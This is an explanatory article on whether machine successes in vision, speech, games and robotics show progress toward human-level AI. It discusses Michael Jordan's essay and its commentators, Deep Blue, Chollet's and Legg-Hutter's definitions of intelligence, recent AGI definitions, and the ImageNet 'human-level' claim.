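# Vision, Speech, Games and Robotics as Progress Toward Human-Level AI

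## The argument that success at human skills is not the main road

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that require intelligence when people do them. Its best-known successes of the 2010s came in four fields. Computer vision identifies what a picture shows, and speech recognition turns spoken words into text. Game-playing programs compete with people at chess, Go and video games. Robotics uses computers to control machines that move and handle things. Newspapers and companies often presented progress in these fields as progress toward human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks people can.

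The four fields became the showcase of AI because anyone who can see, talk and play a game can judge the results, and because a machine that does these things invites comparison with a person. Three of the four are also easy to score, since a picture has a label, a recording has a transcript and a game has a winner. Robotics has no such simple score, but a moving machine looks good on film. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, adds a commercial reason. He says that machine learning, the craft of writing programs that improve their predictions from data, began to give impressive results, particularly on tasks that imitate people, and that someone then started calling the work "AI" because it sounded better. His best guess is that this started in the public relations department of a Californian technology company.

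In his essay "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", Jordan asks whether such successes bring human-level AI closer, and whether they are the way to the machines that would do people the most good. He posted the essay on Medium in 2018, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in its first issue, in July 2019, with eleven comments and his reply. The title is easy to misread, because Jordan accepts that revolutionary forces are at work, among them easy data collection and computing as a utility. He denies that anyone has yet solved the problems these forces have created.

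### Three aims under one name

Jordan complains that people use "AI" for three different aims. One is **human-imitative AI**, the attempt to build a machine with human-level intelligence that seems, at least mentally, to be one of us. This aim goes back to John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, and to Alan Turing, in whose test a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Jordan would like the field to retire that test. He thinks it was useful in philosophy but rewards fakery and is a poor measure for an engineering discipline.

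**Intelligence augmentation** uses computation and data to extend what people can do. A search engine extends memory and factual knowledge, a translation program extends the ability to communicate, and software that generates sounds and images gives artists more to work with. None of these tools has to resemble a mind. Jordan traces the aim to Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who built tools to strengthen human abilities. In a debate with the Rutgers brain scientist Stephen José Hanson, transcribed in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Jordan ranked such tools above the brain-inspired research of the 1970s and 1980s, which he called "more of a side show".

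**Intelligent infrastructure** is a web of computation, data and physical things that supports many people at once, as in transport, medicine, commerce or finance. It has to be designed as a whole system. Jordan thinks a working network of self-driving cars has more in common with air traffic control than with a brain. He told Hanson that the field should see itself as building factory-like systems on a planetary scale. He saw a forerunner in cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's mid-century study of how systems steer themselves by feedback.

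Jordan wants a new branch of engineering for augmentation and infrastructure, modeled on chemical and electrical engineering. People built chemical factories before the science was complete, and they learned from the ones that failed. The Computing Community Consortium (2018), a US body that promotes computing research, drew attention to Jordan's view in the essay that universities have an essential role because they can bring social and cognitive scientists together with computing researchers and statisticians.

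The three aims overlap in practice. Translation is a human skill, and a program that learns from translated texts imitates translators, yet Jordan classes it as augmentation because of what people do with it. Hanson challenged him on this example, recalling that he had asked a Google team at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, a large yearly meeting on machine learning, how their translation program dealt with syntax. The team told him that they knew little about syntax and were not really working with a linguist, yet the results were phenomenal. Jordan replied that this would not do very well in the real world, and Hanson answered that people were already using it successfully. Hanson had the stronger argument, and it counts somewhat against Jordan, because a program built without a theory of language had achieved one of Jordan's own examples of augmentation.

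### Two claims that can come apart

Jordan argues that success in human-imitative AI has been limited, despite what newspapers suggest, and that its full aim remains very far off. He gives more weight to the claim that success in vision, speech, games and robotics is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving important problems of augmentation and infrastructure.

Jordan thinks that success in machine vision, speech, games and robotics is neither sufficient nor necessary for building good infrastructure. It is not sufficient because it doesn't guarantee good infrastructure. A machine could name every object in a street and the city's traffic could still be a mess. It is not necessary because good infrastructure can be built without it. Google's search box, which Jordan credits with having changed humanity, came in the 1990s, well before machines could recognise pictures reliably.

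This claim is weaker than it may sound. Counterexamples can show that something is neither necessary nor sufficient, but not how much it helps, and a fast car does help. The question of how much came up in Jordan's debate with Hanson. Jordan called the game-playing programs of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a "parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath. Hanson brought up DeepMind's work on protein folding, which predicts the shape a protein molecule settles into. Jordan granted that this was a real contribution to knowledge, though not a full solution, but he refused to call it AI because he saw it as optimisation and biological knowledge put together by good engineers.

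Predicting how proteins fold is not a human skill, so the example literally fits Jordan's claim. But the laboratory that did it had worked on games first, and that work may have helped even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient. The relabelling is also risky, because if every result stops counting as AI once it proves useful, then AI can never prove useful, and the claim about relevance becomes true by definition.

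The claim about relevance could hold even if the claim about progress were false. Even if machines saw, listened, played and handled objects as well as people do, a hospital could still apply a risk figure to patients whom it does not fit, as happened in Jordan's story about an ultrasound scan. People could also still have built search engines without giving machines any of those skills. So evidence that machines have caught up with people in the four fields does not refute Jordan on relevance. But his sentence is only about success in those fields. If "success" comes to mean complete human-level AI, it is much harder to deny that success would be sufficient, since a machine with all the abilities of a good engineer could presumably do the engineering. Jordan replies to this with a separate argument, an analogy with chemists who wait for an artificial chemist.

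Of the two claims, the one about progress is more vulnerable to later developments, because it describes the state of AI at a particular time. Jordan made it in 2018 and has repeated it since. The Institute (2021), a publication of the engineers' association IEEE, printed his view that computers would not match people at abstract reasoning about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future". The chatbot ChatGPT came out a year later. In HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, an article from 2025 or later, Jordan and other academics still held that AI was far from surpassing human intelligence and that generative models, which produce text and images, would not get it there. More recently he seems to emphasize the claim about relevance, judging by the title of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (May 2026), a podcast interview in which he explained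 why it matters that he has never thought of himself as an AI researcher.

### How the machines learn

What the successes of the 2010s tell us about intelligence depends partly on how the machines acquired their skills. Most of these machines were neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A picture, for example, enters the network as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer scores each possible answer, such as "cat" or "dog". The weights start out random, so the answers are useless at first. Training corrects the weights again and again.

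A network with a single weight *w*, whose output is *w* times the input, is enough to show the correction. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 3 and the starting weight is 0.5. The output is 1, and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error as the weight changes, 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means a larger weight would reduce the error. The training program therefore moves the weight against the slope by a fraction of the slope's size, say a tenth, which takes *w* from 0.5 to 1.3. The output becomes 2.6 and the error drops to 0.16. Large networks have billions of weights, and a procedure called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to find all their slopes in one backward pass.

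This procedure requires no theory of the brain, despite the word "neural". Jordan had once worked next door to David Rumelhart, the psychologist who developed backpropagation for neural networks, and he told Hanson that Rumelhart had reinvented something control engineers already had in the 1960s. Those engineers had no interest in brains. In IEEE Spectrum's *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (2014), Jordan had already called it "patently false" that deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) draws on an understanding of how the brain works. Hanson did not dispute the mathematics, but he saw something "very biological" in the way the networks organise themselves, and he thought their behaviour had properties that nobody could predict from the equations. The networks could resemble brains without anyone having designed them to, but this is Hanson's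 impression, and AIhub's transcript contains no test of it.

In supervised learning, people supply the right answer that the correction step needs. Vicki Boykis, in the newsletter *Normcore Tech*, uses the example of an app from a television comedy that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. A person can tell at a glance, but the network needs a training set of example pictures labeled with the right answers, and people do much of the work of preparing one by hand.

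In *Comments on Michael Jordan’s Essay “The AI Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”*, the statistician David Donoho (2019) used the term "recycled intelligence" for what results when people record what they do when they face a task and a machine reuses the records to make new decisions. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) reproduces the core of his argument. The machine's decisions may match or beat the human ones, because a machine does not tire or act on impulse. Donoho refuses to call this augmentation, since it does not extend what people can do. He also thinks it risky, because the recycled answers may be systematically wrong. He gives the example of a spelling checker, which is as likely to introduce a memorable mistake into a careful speller's writing as to remove one.

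Donoho is right about where the skill comes from, but he seems too strict about augmentation. A search engine also gives people what others wrote, and it extends its users' memory. A skill common among specialists may be new to everyone else, so whether recycling it widens anyone's abilities depends on who gets the result.

Jordan found the phrase "spot-on" for supervised learning, but pointed out that it does not cover AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Korean champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo is his example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The program tries a move, a simulator works out what follows, and the training procedure strengthens the choices that led to a win. After a vast number of attempts, the successful choices dominate. Jordan calls this "trial-and-error-with-simulator intelligence". It suits Go because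 the rules are complete and losing a game does no harm, so a computer can play as many games as it has time for. Few tasks outside games have such an exact simulator, and in a hospital, learning by trial and error would harm patients.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who also commented on the essay, asked whether these two kinds of learning together amount to what McCarthy wanted. Jordan did not think so in 2019, and found it inexplicable that companies selling the technology believed the goal was within reach.

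### The comments of 2019

Most of the invited commentators accepted Jordan's framing. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”*, Barbara Grosz (2019) agreed that the field needs an engineering discipline whose systems "should be built to work as claimed", and that many people had lost sight of how rich human intelligence is. She thought the essay lacked a lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge. Jordan read her comment as reviving an old dispute between AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, and declined to take a side.

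The statisticians Candès, Duchi and Sabatti (2019) strengthened Jordan's case by adding that a machine built to imitate people inherits their limits. Jordan agreed, and observed that it had been useful for technology to go beyond visible light. Maria Fasli countered that people, for all their flaws, decide fairly well under uncertainty and carry what they learn from one problem into a completely different domain. Jordan welcomed this point, partly because he did not want readers to think that he opposed research on human-imitative AI, which he considers as grand and worthy as the study of the brain.

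Jordan counted two commentators as opponents. One was Andrew Lo, a financial economist, who described AI as a once unified field that was splitting apart because of its success, and hoped it would reunite. Lo also proposed modeling people on computers, including their lapses, to design tools that improve their decisions. Jordan rejected Lo's history of the field but thought the proposal was perfectly reasonable, and considered it intelligence augmentation by another name. The two therefore disagreed less on substance than the label "opponent" suggests.

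Brendan McCord raised a more fundamental objection, asking what should guide researchers if the brain does not. He found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be". Jordan answered that a market, which supplies a city's restaurants with ingredients although nobody directs the whole, is intelligent by any reasonable definition. That is debatable, since a market relies on human minds throughout. But McCord's question is about where researchers should look for ideas. Even if the brain were the only available model of intelligence, it would not follow that a machine that sees and hears well is what a hospital or a transport system lacks.

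## What "progress toward human-level AI" can mean

Jordan's claim that human-level AI remains far off, despite the successes in vision, speech and games, depends on what would count as getting closer to it. People who call a result a step toward human-level AI may mean that the system could be part of a human-level AI, or that its method could work on other tasks. They may also mean that its score measures general ability, as an exam is supposed to do for a student, or that its success could bring money, hardware and people into the field. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence, because a result can support one without supporting the others.

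Computer chess is a good test case because it has a long history and nobody disputes the outcome. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer IBM built to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½.

### Four claims about one chess program

Deep Blue chose its moves by a form of minimax search. The program builds a branching tree of its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. As Ensmenger explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), no computer could follow this tree to the end, because a player has about 38 legal moves and a typical master's game lasts about 84 turns. The program therefore stops at some depth, which averaged 17 or 18 turns for Deep Blue. It scores the positions it has reached, for example by counting a pawn as one point and a queen as nine, and then works backwards, assuming that each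 side will choose its best move. Suppose the program is playing White and can choose move A or move B. Black's two possible replies to A lead to scores of +3 and −2 for White, and the two replies to B lead to +1 and 0. Black would answer A with the reply worth −2 and B with the reply worth 0, so the program plays B.

A human-level AI could use such a program as a part, much as a person uses a pocket calculator. Almost any working program meets that standard, and a part is only interesting if it fills a gap. Deep Blue filled a very small one. The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) pointed out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that it could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or discuss the game it had just won.

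Minimax carries over to other tasks only if they resemble chess. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) describes what makes chess convenient: both players know the whole position, chance plays no part, and the rules fix exactly what each move does. A doctor or a driver has none of these advantages. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) recalls that researchers once expected the techniques behind a strong chess program to be useful for real-world problems, and says flatly that this did not happen. That may be slightly too harsh, since AlphaGo later combined another kind of tree search with neural networks, though Go is also a board game.

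A chess result is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. Legg and Hutter (2007) observed in *Universal Intelligence* that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Chess did more for the field's reputation. Minimax programs got stronger with every faster computer, so Ensmenger notes that chess researchers could show constant progress while much of AI was falling short of what researchers had promised. Deep Blue's victory also brought enormous publicity. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) found no speculative claims in the technical paper by Deep Blue's engineers, but the *Weekly Standard* ran "Be Afraid", an article speculating about machines with consciousness and free will.

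Attention of this kind can do harm. Ensmenger thinks the success of minimax distracted researchers from methods that would have taught them more. Funders drawn in by high hopes can also withdraw their money. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how the optimism of the 1960s ended in sharp funding cuts after critical government reports in Britain and the United States.

### The case for starting with chess

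In 1950 Turing asked where researchers should start if they wanted machines to eventually compete with people in all intellectual fields. They could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or they could give a machine good sense organs and teach it to understand and speak English. He did not know which was right and thought they should try both.

The argument for chess that took shape over the next decades runs roughly as follows.

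1. People need planning, evaluation, memory and learning to play chess well.
2. A machine that plays chess well must therefore have these abilities.
3. The abilities are general, so they will be useful for other tasks.
4. A machine that plays chess well is therefore a step toward human-level AI.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and William Chase still reasoned like this in 1973, writing that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

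The mistake is to assume that what holds for people also holds for machines. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that people use general abilities when they play chess, but he denies that chess requires them. Someone with general abilities can learn chess, but there is no clear path from chess to general abilities. Roitblat identifies the error as affirming the consequent. A machine with general intelligence would pass the test, but a machine that passes may have used a method that works only for that test. The argument has the same weakness when the task is labelling photographs or transcribing telephone calls.

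*The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) credits the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod with calling chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. Kronrod may have been defending himself against physicists who complained that he was using their computer time for a chess match, but the comparison is a good one. Geneticists chose the fruit fly because it breeds in two weeks and thousands fit in a bottle, even though nobody wants better fruit flies. Chess is similarly convenient for experiments on how thinking works. If that is its purpose, progress means what researchers learn, and they may learn more from a program that loses than from one that wins.

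McCarthy used a chess endgame position to show what there was to learn. A human player sees that the white king can walk around a wall of pawns and capture one of them, while the black king has to stay close to another white pawn to stop it from becoming a queen. The plan takes at most ten moves. If the white king started farther away, it might take 14, but it would be no harder for a person. McCarthy asked some participants in the 1989 computer chess championship to try the position on their programs. All the programs solved it within twenty seconds, but by brute force, so their success didn't explain how a person comes up with the plan.

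By 1997, when he published *AI as Sport*, McCarthy thought that the field had largely wasted chess as a research tool. He compared computer chess to a genetics in which researchers had concentrated on racing fruit flies since 1910 and had mainly produced "very fast fruit flies". Early chess programs examined only the promising moves, and one Soviet program could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a similar position. Programmers gave up both of these human methods because raw computing power won more games. Programs also never learned to divide the board into regions and analyze each separately. McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares, where people would play almost as well as before but the programs of 1997 could not have searched deeply. He wanted tournaments to limit computation severely, for example to one second per move on a standard machine.

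Chess was not a complete failure as AI's fruit fly. McCarthy's student Barbara Liskov found that chess books teach certain endgames by showing how to tell whether one position is better than another, rather than by giving a procedure to follow. Her finding was about how people reason, and she didn't need a champion program to reach it.

### The first-step fallacy

In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) disputed the idea that narrow successes add up to progress toward human-level AI. The term "first-step fallacy" comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of machine translation. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus describing the fallacy as the belief that all work on computer intelligence lies on a single line leading to AI, so that even a trivial improvement to a program counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that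 the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. A narrow success is progress toward human-level AI only if more successes of the same kind would eventually lead there.
2. The success itself is no evidence of that, because a method can improve for years and then reach its limit, as climbing does at the top of the tree.
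3. Human-level AI needs common sense, which may take a different kind of method.
4. So a narrow success is no evidence of progress toward human-level AI.

The argument's first step is too strong. Human-level AI might have many parts built by different methods, and a good method for one part would be progress even if it could never supply the others. The rest of the argument shows only that a conclusion doesn't follow, not that it is false. Early work on rockets was also very far from reaching the moon, but it was a real first step. Rocketry, unlike climbing trees, can be extended, and researchers can check whether an AI method can be extended by trying it on tasks it wasn't designed for.

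Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies about AI, the first of which is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. She also warns against assuming that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. The opposite is often true, an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

Mitchell's warning about names matters most for test scores. McDermott complained in 1976 that a programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" will probably mislead himself, and should call it "G0034" and see whether he still believes it understands anything. Mitchell finds the same problem in benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension". When a program outscored a group of people, typically online workers, on one of these benchmarks, headlines said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the benchmark tested only a limited kind of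 reading, and a program could do well on many such tests by using statistical shortcuts.

Mitchell's criticism of the last item on her list, the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, has held up less well as an objection to AI. She cites research suggesting that human concepts depend on having a body, but this leaves open whether a machine could get similar abilities in another way. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026), a survey of the debate for *Fortune*, reports that by March 2026 AI models could exceed most people in mathematics and factual recall. These models did not gain those abilities by moving about in the world. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Mitchell counted conversational companions among the technologies that had turned out much harder than expected.

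### When critics drop a test

Defenders of AI often reply that critics abandon each test as soon as a machine passes it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who respond to every success with "that's not thinking". Schaul and colleagues list arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as abilities that people stopped treating as signs of intelligence once machines surpassed humans at them. In 1950, Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, predicted that a successful program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

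Chollet answers that the critics were right to change their minds. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess also helps people learn other things. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in people. A machine may have got the same skill from its engineers, in which case the skill reflects their intelligence. Chollet concludes that no task can demonstrate intelligence through skill alone, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

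This seems right about chess, but critics can still be faulted. Someone who said in advance that chess required general intelligence, as Roitblat reports of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, made a prediction that failed. It is reasonable to drop the test after that, provided one also becomes less confident about the next test. A critic who cannot name any result that would count is no longer making a claim about machines. Jordan came close to this when he granted that DeepMind's work on protein folding was valuable but refused to call it AI. Chollet did better by publishing his own test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC. He has had to replace it too, and the third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026.

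Some critics of Deep Blue made a worse argument, that it had no intelligence at all because it searched "blindly" and understood nothing. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not intelligent, just as no single neuron is intelligent. To him, denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess made no more sense than denying that airplanes fly on the grounds that their wings stay still. He judged Deep Blue to be "a little bit" intelligent and objected to its narrowness, a point on which he and Chollet largely agree. How a machine works matters here mainly because it helps predict what else the machine could do.

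### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a definition of intelligence that a high score alone would not satisfy. He argues that engineers can raise a system's score by building their own knowledge into it or by giving it unlimited training data. In the extreme case, a program could store a huge table of situations from a video game with a good action for each, and look up the nearest match to each new situation. With a dense enough table, it would play very well but be no better at anything else.

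He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified symbols, the intelligence of a system over some range of tasks is

I = average over the tasks of [ w × S × G / (P + E) ]

Here *S* is the skill the system reaches on a task, and *w* is the value people place on that skill. *P* stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system has before training. *E* stands for experience, the relevant new information it receives during training. *G* is the difficulty of generalizing, or how far the test goes beyond what the system could have prepared for.

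Chollet measures *P*, *E* and *G* relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If *P* is 0.1, the untrained system already contains a tenth of the solution. *G* is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. *G* is zero if that program also handles the test. *E* can be larger than 1 because a slow learner has to see the same information several times, and each time counts. The full formula also averages over the courses that training might take.

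Suppose two systems learn a new board game and both reach a skill of 0.8. Let *w* be 1, *G* be 0.5 and *P* be 0.1 for both. The quick learner needs experience of 0.4 and the slow learner needs 1.9. The quick learner scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8, and the slow learner scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.2. They play equally well, but by this measure the quick learner is four times as intelligent. A program that contains the complete solution before it starts, roughly as Deep Blue did, has a *G* of zero, so it scores zero however well it plays.

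Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. Chollet accepts that the choice of tasks and of their values is also subjective. He wants human-like AI measured on tasks that matter to people.

It is harder to say whether human-level AI has to learn efficiently. A machine might need a thousand times as much practice as a person for every task, get that practice, and then do everything that people do. It would score badly on Chollet's measure, but most people would still call it human-level. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure if the task is fixed in advance and is all that anyone wants. His argument for measuring efficiency concerns situations that the designers did not foresee. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of human work consists of such situations, and how quickly a machine could be trained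 for them.

### Reward in every computable world

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had proposed a more abstract definition twelve years earlier. They took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that takes in actions and returns observations and a reward. It could be a game of chess, or a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads. Legg and Hutter put the idea into one formula:

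Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent π, and the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

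In a hypothetical example, an environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024. An agent that is perfect in the 10-bit environment but gets no reward elsewhere scores about 0.001. An agent that gets half the reward in the 3-bit environment and none elsewhere scores 0.0625, about 64 times as much. Chess takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that would be hopeless at chess, which keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations and usually repeats the best one.

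The weights express Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is following this rule, because a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers but gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The weighting is certainly odd if one cares about usefulness, because success in a complex environment such as a hospital would add almost nothing to the score, while success in countless toy worlds would add a lot.

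The formula is also impossible to compute, and it doesn't account for computing time. Schaul and colleagues pointed out that two agents with the same behavior get the same score even if one needs infinitely more time to compute its actions. They suggested a practical substitute that samples many games and limits the time for each.

The two definitions lead to the same judgement of Deep Blue but treat built-in knowledge differently. An agent built with the knowledge of how to act in a great many environments would score very well on Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts only reward. Chollet's measure would lower that agent's score by dividing by its built-in knowledge. Chollet also doubts that universal intelligence is a sensible goal, because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when psychologists asked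 them for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule.

### Definitions in use in 2025 and 2026

Companies and researchers now mostly talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across a vast range of cognitive skills. Kahn collected definitions of AGI with very different requirements.

| Source of the definition | What would count as AGI |
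|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, 2023, as reported in 2024 | Technology that can generate at least $100 billion in profits |
| Legg in an interview, 2025 | An agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people typically can |
| Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others, 2025 | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured in ten domains |
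| Google DeepMind, March 2026 | At least the median human level in each of ten faculties |
| The podcaster Lex Fridman, March 2026 | AI that can start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion |

DeepMind's version, co-written by Legg, is a taxonomy of ten cognitive faculties, including perception, reasoning, memory, learning, attention and social cognition. The researchers propose comparing machines on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. They call the models of early 2026 "jagged" because these could beat most people at some things but fall far behind average people in learning from experience, keeping long-term memories or understanding social situations. Existing tests for five of the faculties were so weak that DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for better ones.

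Progress in vision counts directly under this scheme, since perception is one of the ten faculties, but it can't make up for a poor memory. Hendrycks, Bengio and their colleagues also use ten domains, which they took from a well-tested psychological model of human abilities, and they report a single percentage. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. Gains in any domain can raise the percentage, so it may show progress when DeepMind's requirement, which depends on the weakest faculty, shows none. GPT-5 has had several successors, so the figure is old.

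The economic definitions don't consider how a system acquired its skills. A machine that could do most paid work after enormous training would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter even if it learned much more slowly than people do. It would not meet DeepMind's definition, which requires a machine to match the median adult in faculties that include learning. The profit clause is even less related to intelligence, since a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product.

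Jordan suspects that a public relations department put the label "AI" on machine learning. According to Kahn, some people are similarly suspicious of "AGI" and say that technology companies like the term because it is ill-defined and makes it easy to announce big strides. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, gave them some support in March 2026 when he told Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI". He was using the standard of the billion-dollar business, and added that the business would not have to last. Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which was founded to build AGI, has called it "a very sloppy term".

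The suspicion is fair for the slogans, but it applies less to some definitions than to others. DeepMind's criterion specifies the abilities, the people to compare with and the level to reach, and the models of March 2026 did not meet it. A company that wanted an easy announcement is unlikely to have chosen it.

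## Image recognition: what human-level scores did and did not show

Perception is one of the ten faculties in DeepMind's scheme. Recognising what a photograph shows was the first perceptual skill at which researchers prominently announced that a machine had beaten people. They announced this in February 2015, after a program made slightly fewer mistakes than a person on pictures from the ImageNet contest. The contest's fixed pictures and exact scoring rule make it possible to work out how much the result meant.

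### From pixels to a label

The program was a convolutional network, a neural network whose early layers apply the same small grid of weights, or filter, all over the picture. Suppose a filter has three rows, each holding the weights −1, 0 and 1. The program lays the filter over a patch of nine pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight that covers it, and adds the products. If the patch is dark (0) in its left and middle columns and bright (1) in its right column, the sum is 3. If the patch is equally bright throughout, the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum is 0. A large sum therefore marks a vertical edge with the bright side on the right. The program repeats the calculation across the whole picture to produce a map of all such edges.

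A real network has many filters in each layer, and training finds their weights. The second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers can respond to larger patterns, such as a wheel or an eye. Many networks also shrink the maps between layers by keeping only the largest number in each small block, which helps them recognize a wheel even if it shifts by a few pixels. A formula called softmax turns the last layer's scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car become 67%, 24% and 9%.

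### What the contest measured

A group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet by collecting photographs from the web and paying online workers to check what they showed. The yearly ImageNet contest began in 2010 and gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, in 1,000 categories that included more than a hundred breeds of dog. The organisers then scored the programs on 100,000 other photographs, whose labels they kept secret.

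The usual score was the top-5 error. A program names five categories for each photograph and makes an error if none of them is the official label. If the label is "desk" and the program answers lamp, monitor, desk, keyboard and mouse, the answer counts as correct. A program that fails on 5,000 of the 100,000 photographs has a top-5 error of 5%. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph often contains several things but had only one label. The rule also makes the test easier for a program that can't tell five similar breeds of dog apart.

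In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards. *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026) calls AlexNet's win the turning point that brought deep learning to computer vision. In 2014 the winning network, Google's GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.7%.

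A Microsoft team (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) then reached an error rate of 4.94% and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the title of their paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Later that year the team reduced this to 3.57% with much deeper networks, which used residual connections to carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

### The person behind the human score

The human error rate in this comparison, 5.1%, was essentially one man's score. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) describe the test in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the contest, using a screen that listed all 1,000 categories with example pictures. A second person, who practised on only 100 photographs and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%. "Human level" could therefore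 have meant 5% or 12%, depending on who took the test and how much they had practised.

Even if Karpathy can stand for people in general, his sample was small. An error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 photographs has a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. Microsoft's 4.94% in February 2015 was well inside that margin, so it was not evidence that its system was better than Karpathy. The 3.57% at the end of the year was outside the margin.

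Karpathy's mistakes are more informative than his score. He made 76, and in about 28 of them he confused similar categories, such as breeds of dog. In about 18 others he had not realised that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet made 102 mistakes on the same photographs, but only 7 were about fine distinctions. The comparison therefore partly measured familiarity with dog breeds, since GoogLeNet had studied thousands of pictures of dogs and Karpathy had not. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects and with photographs altered with a colour filter. Kaiming He and colleagues claimed in the title of their paper to have surpassed human-level performance, but they wrote in the text that their result did not show machine vision to be better in general, and that machines still made obvious errors with everyday objects.

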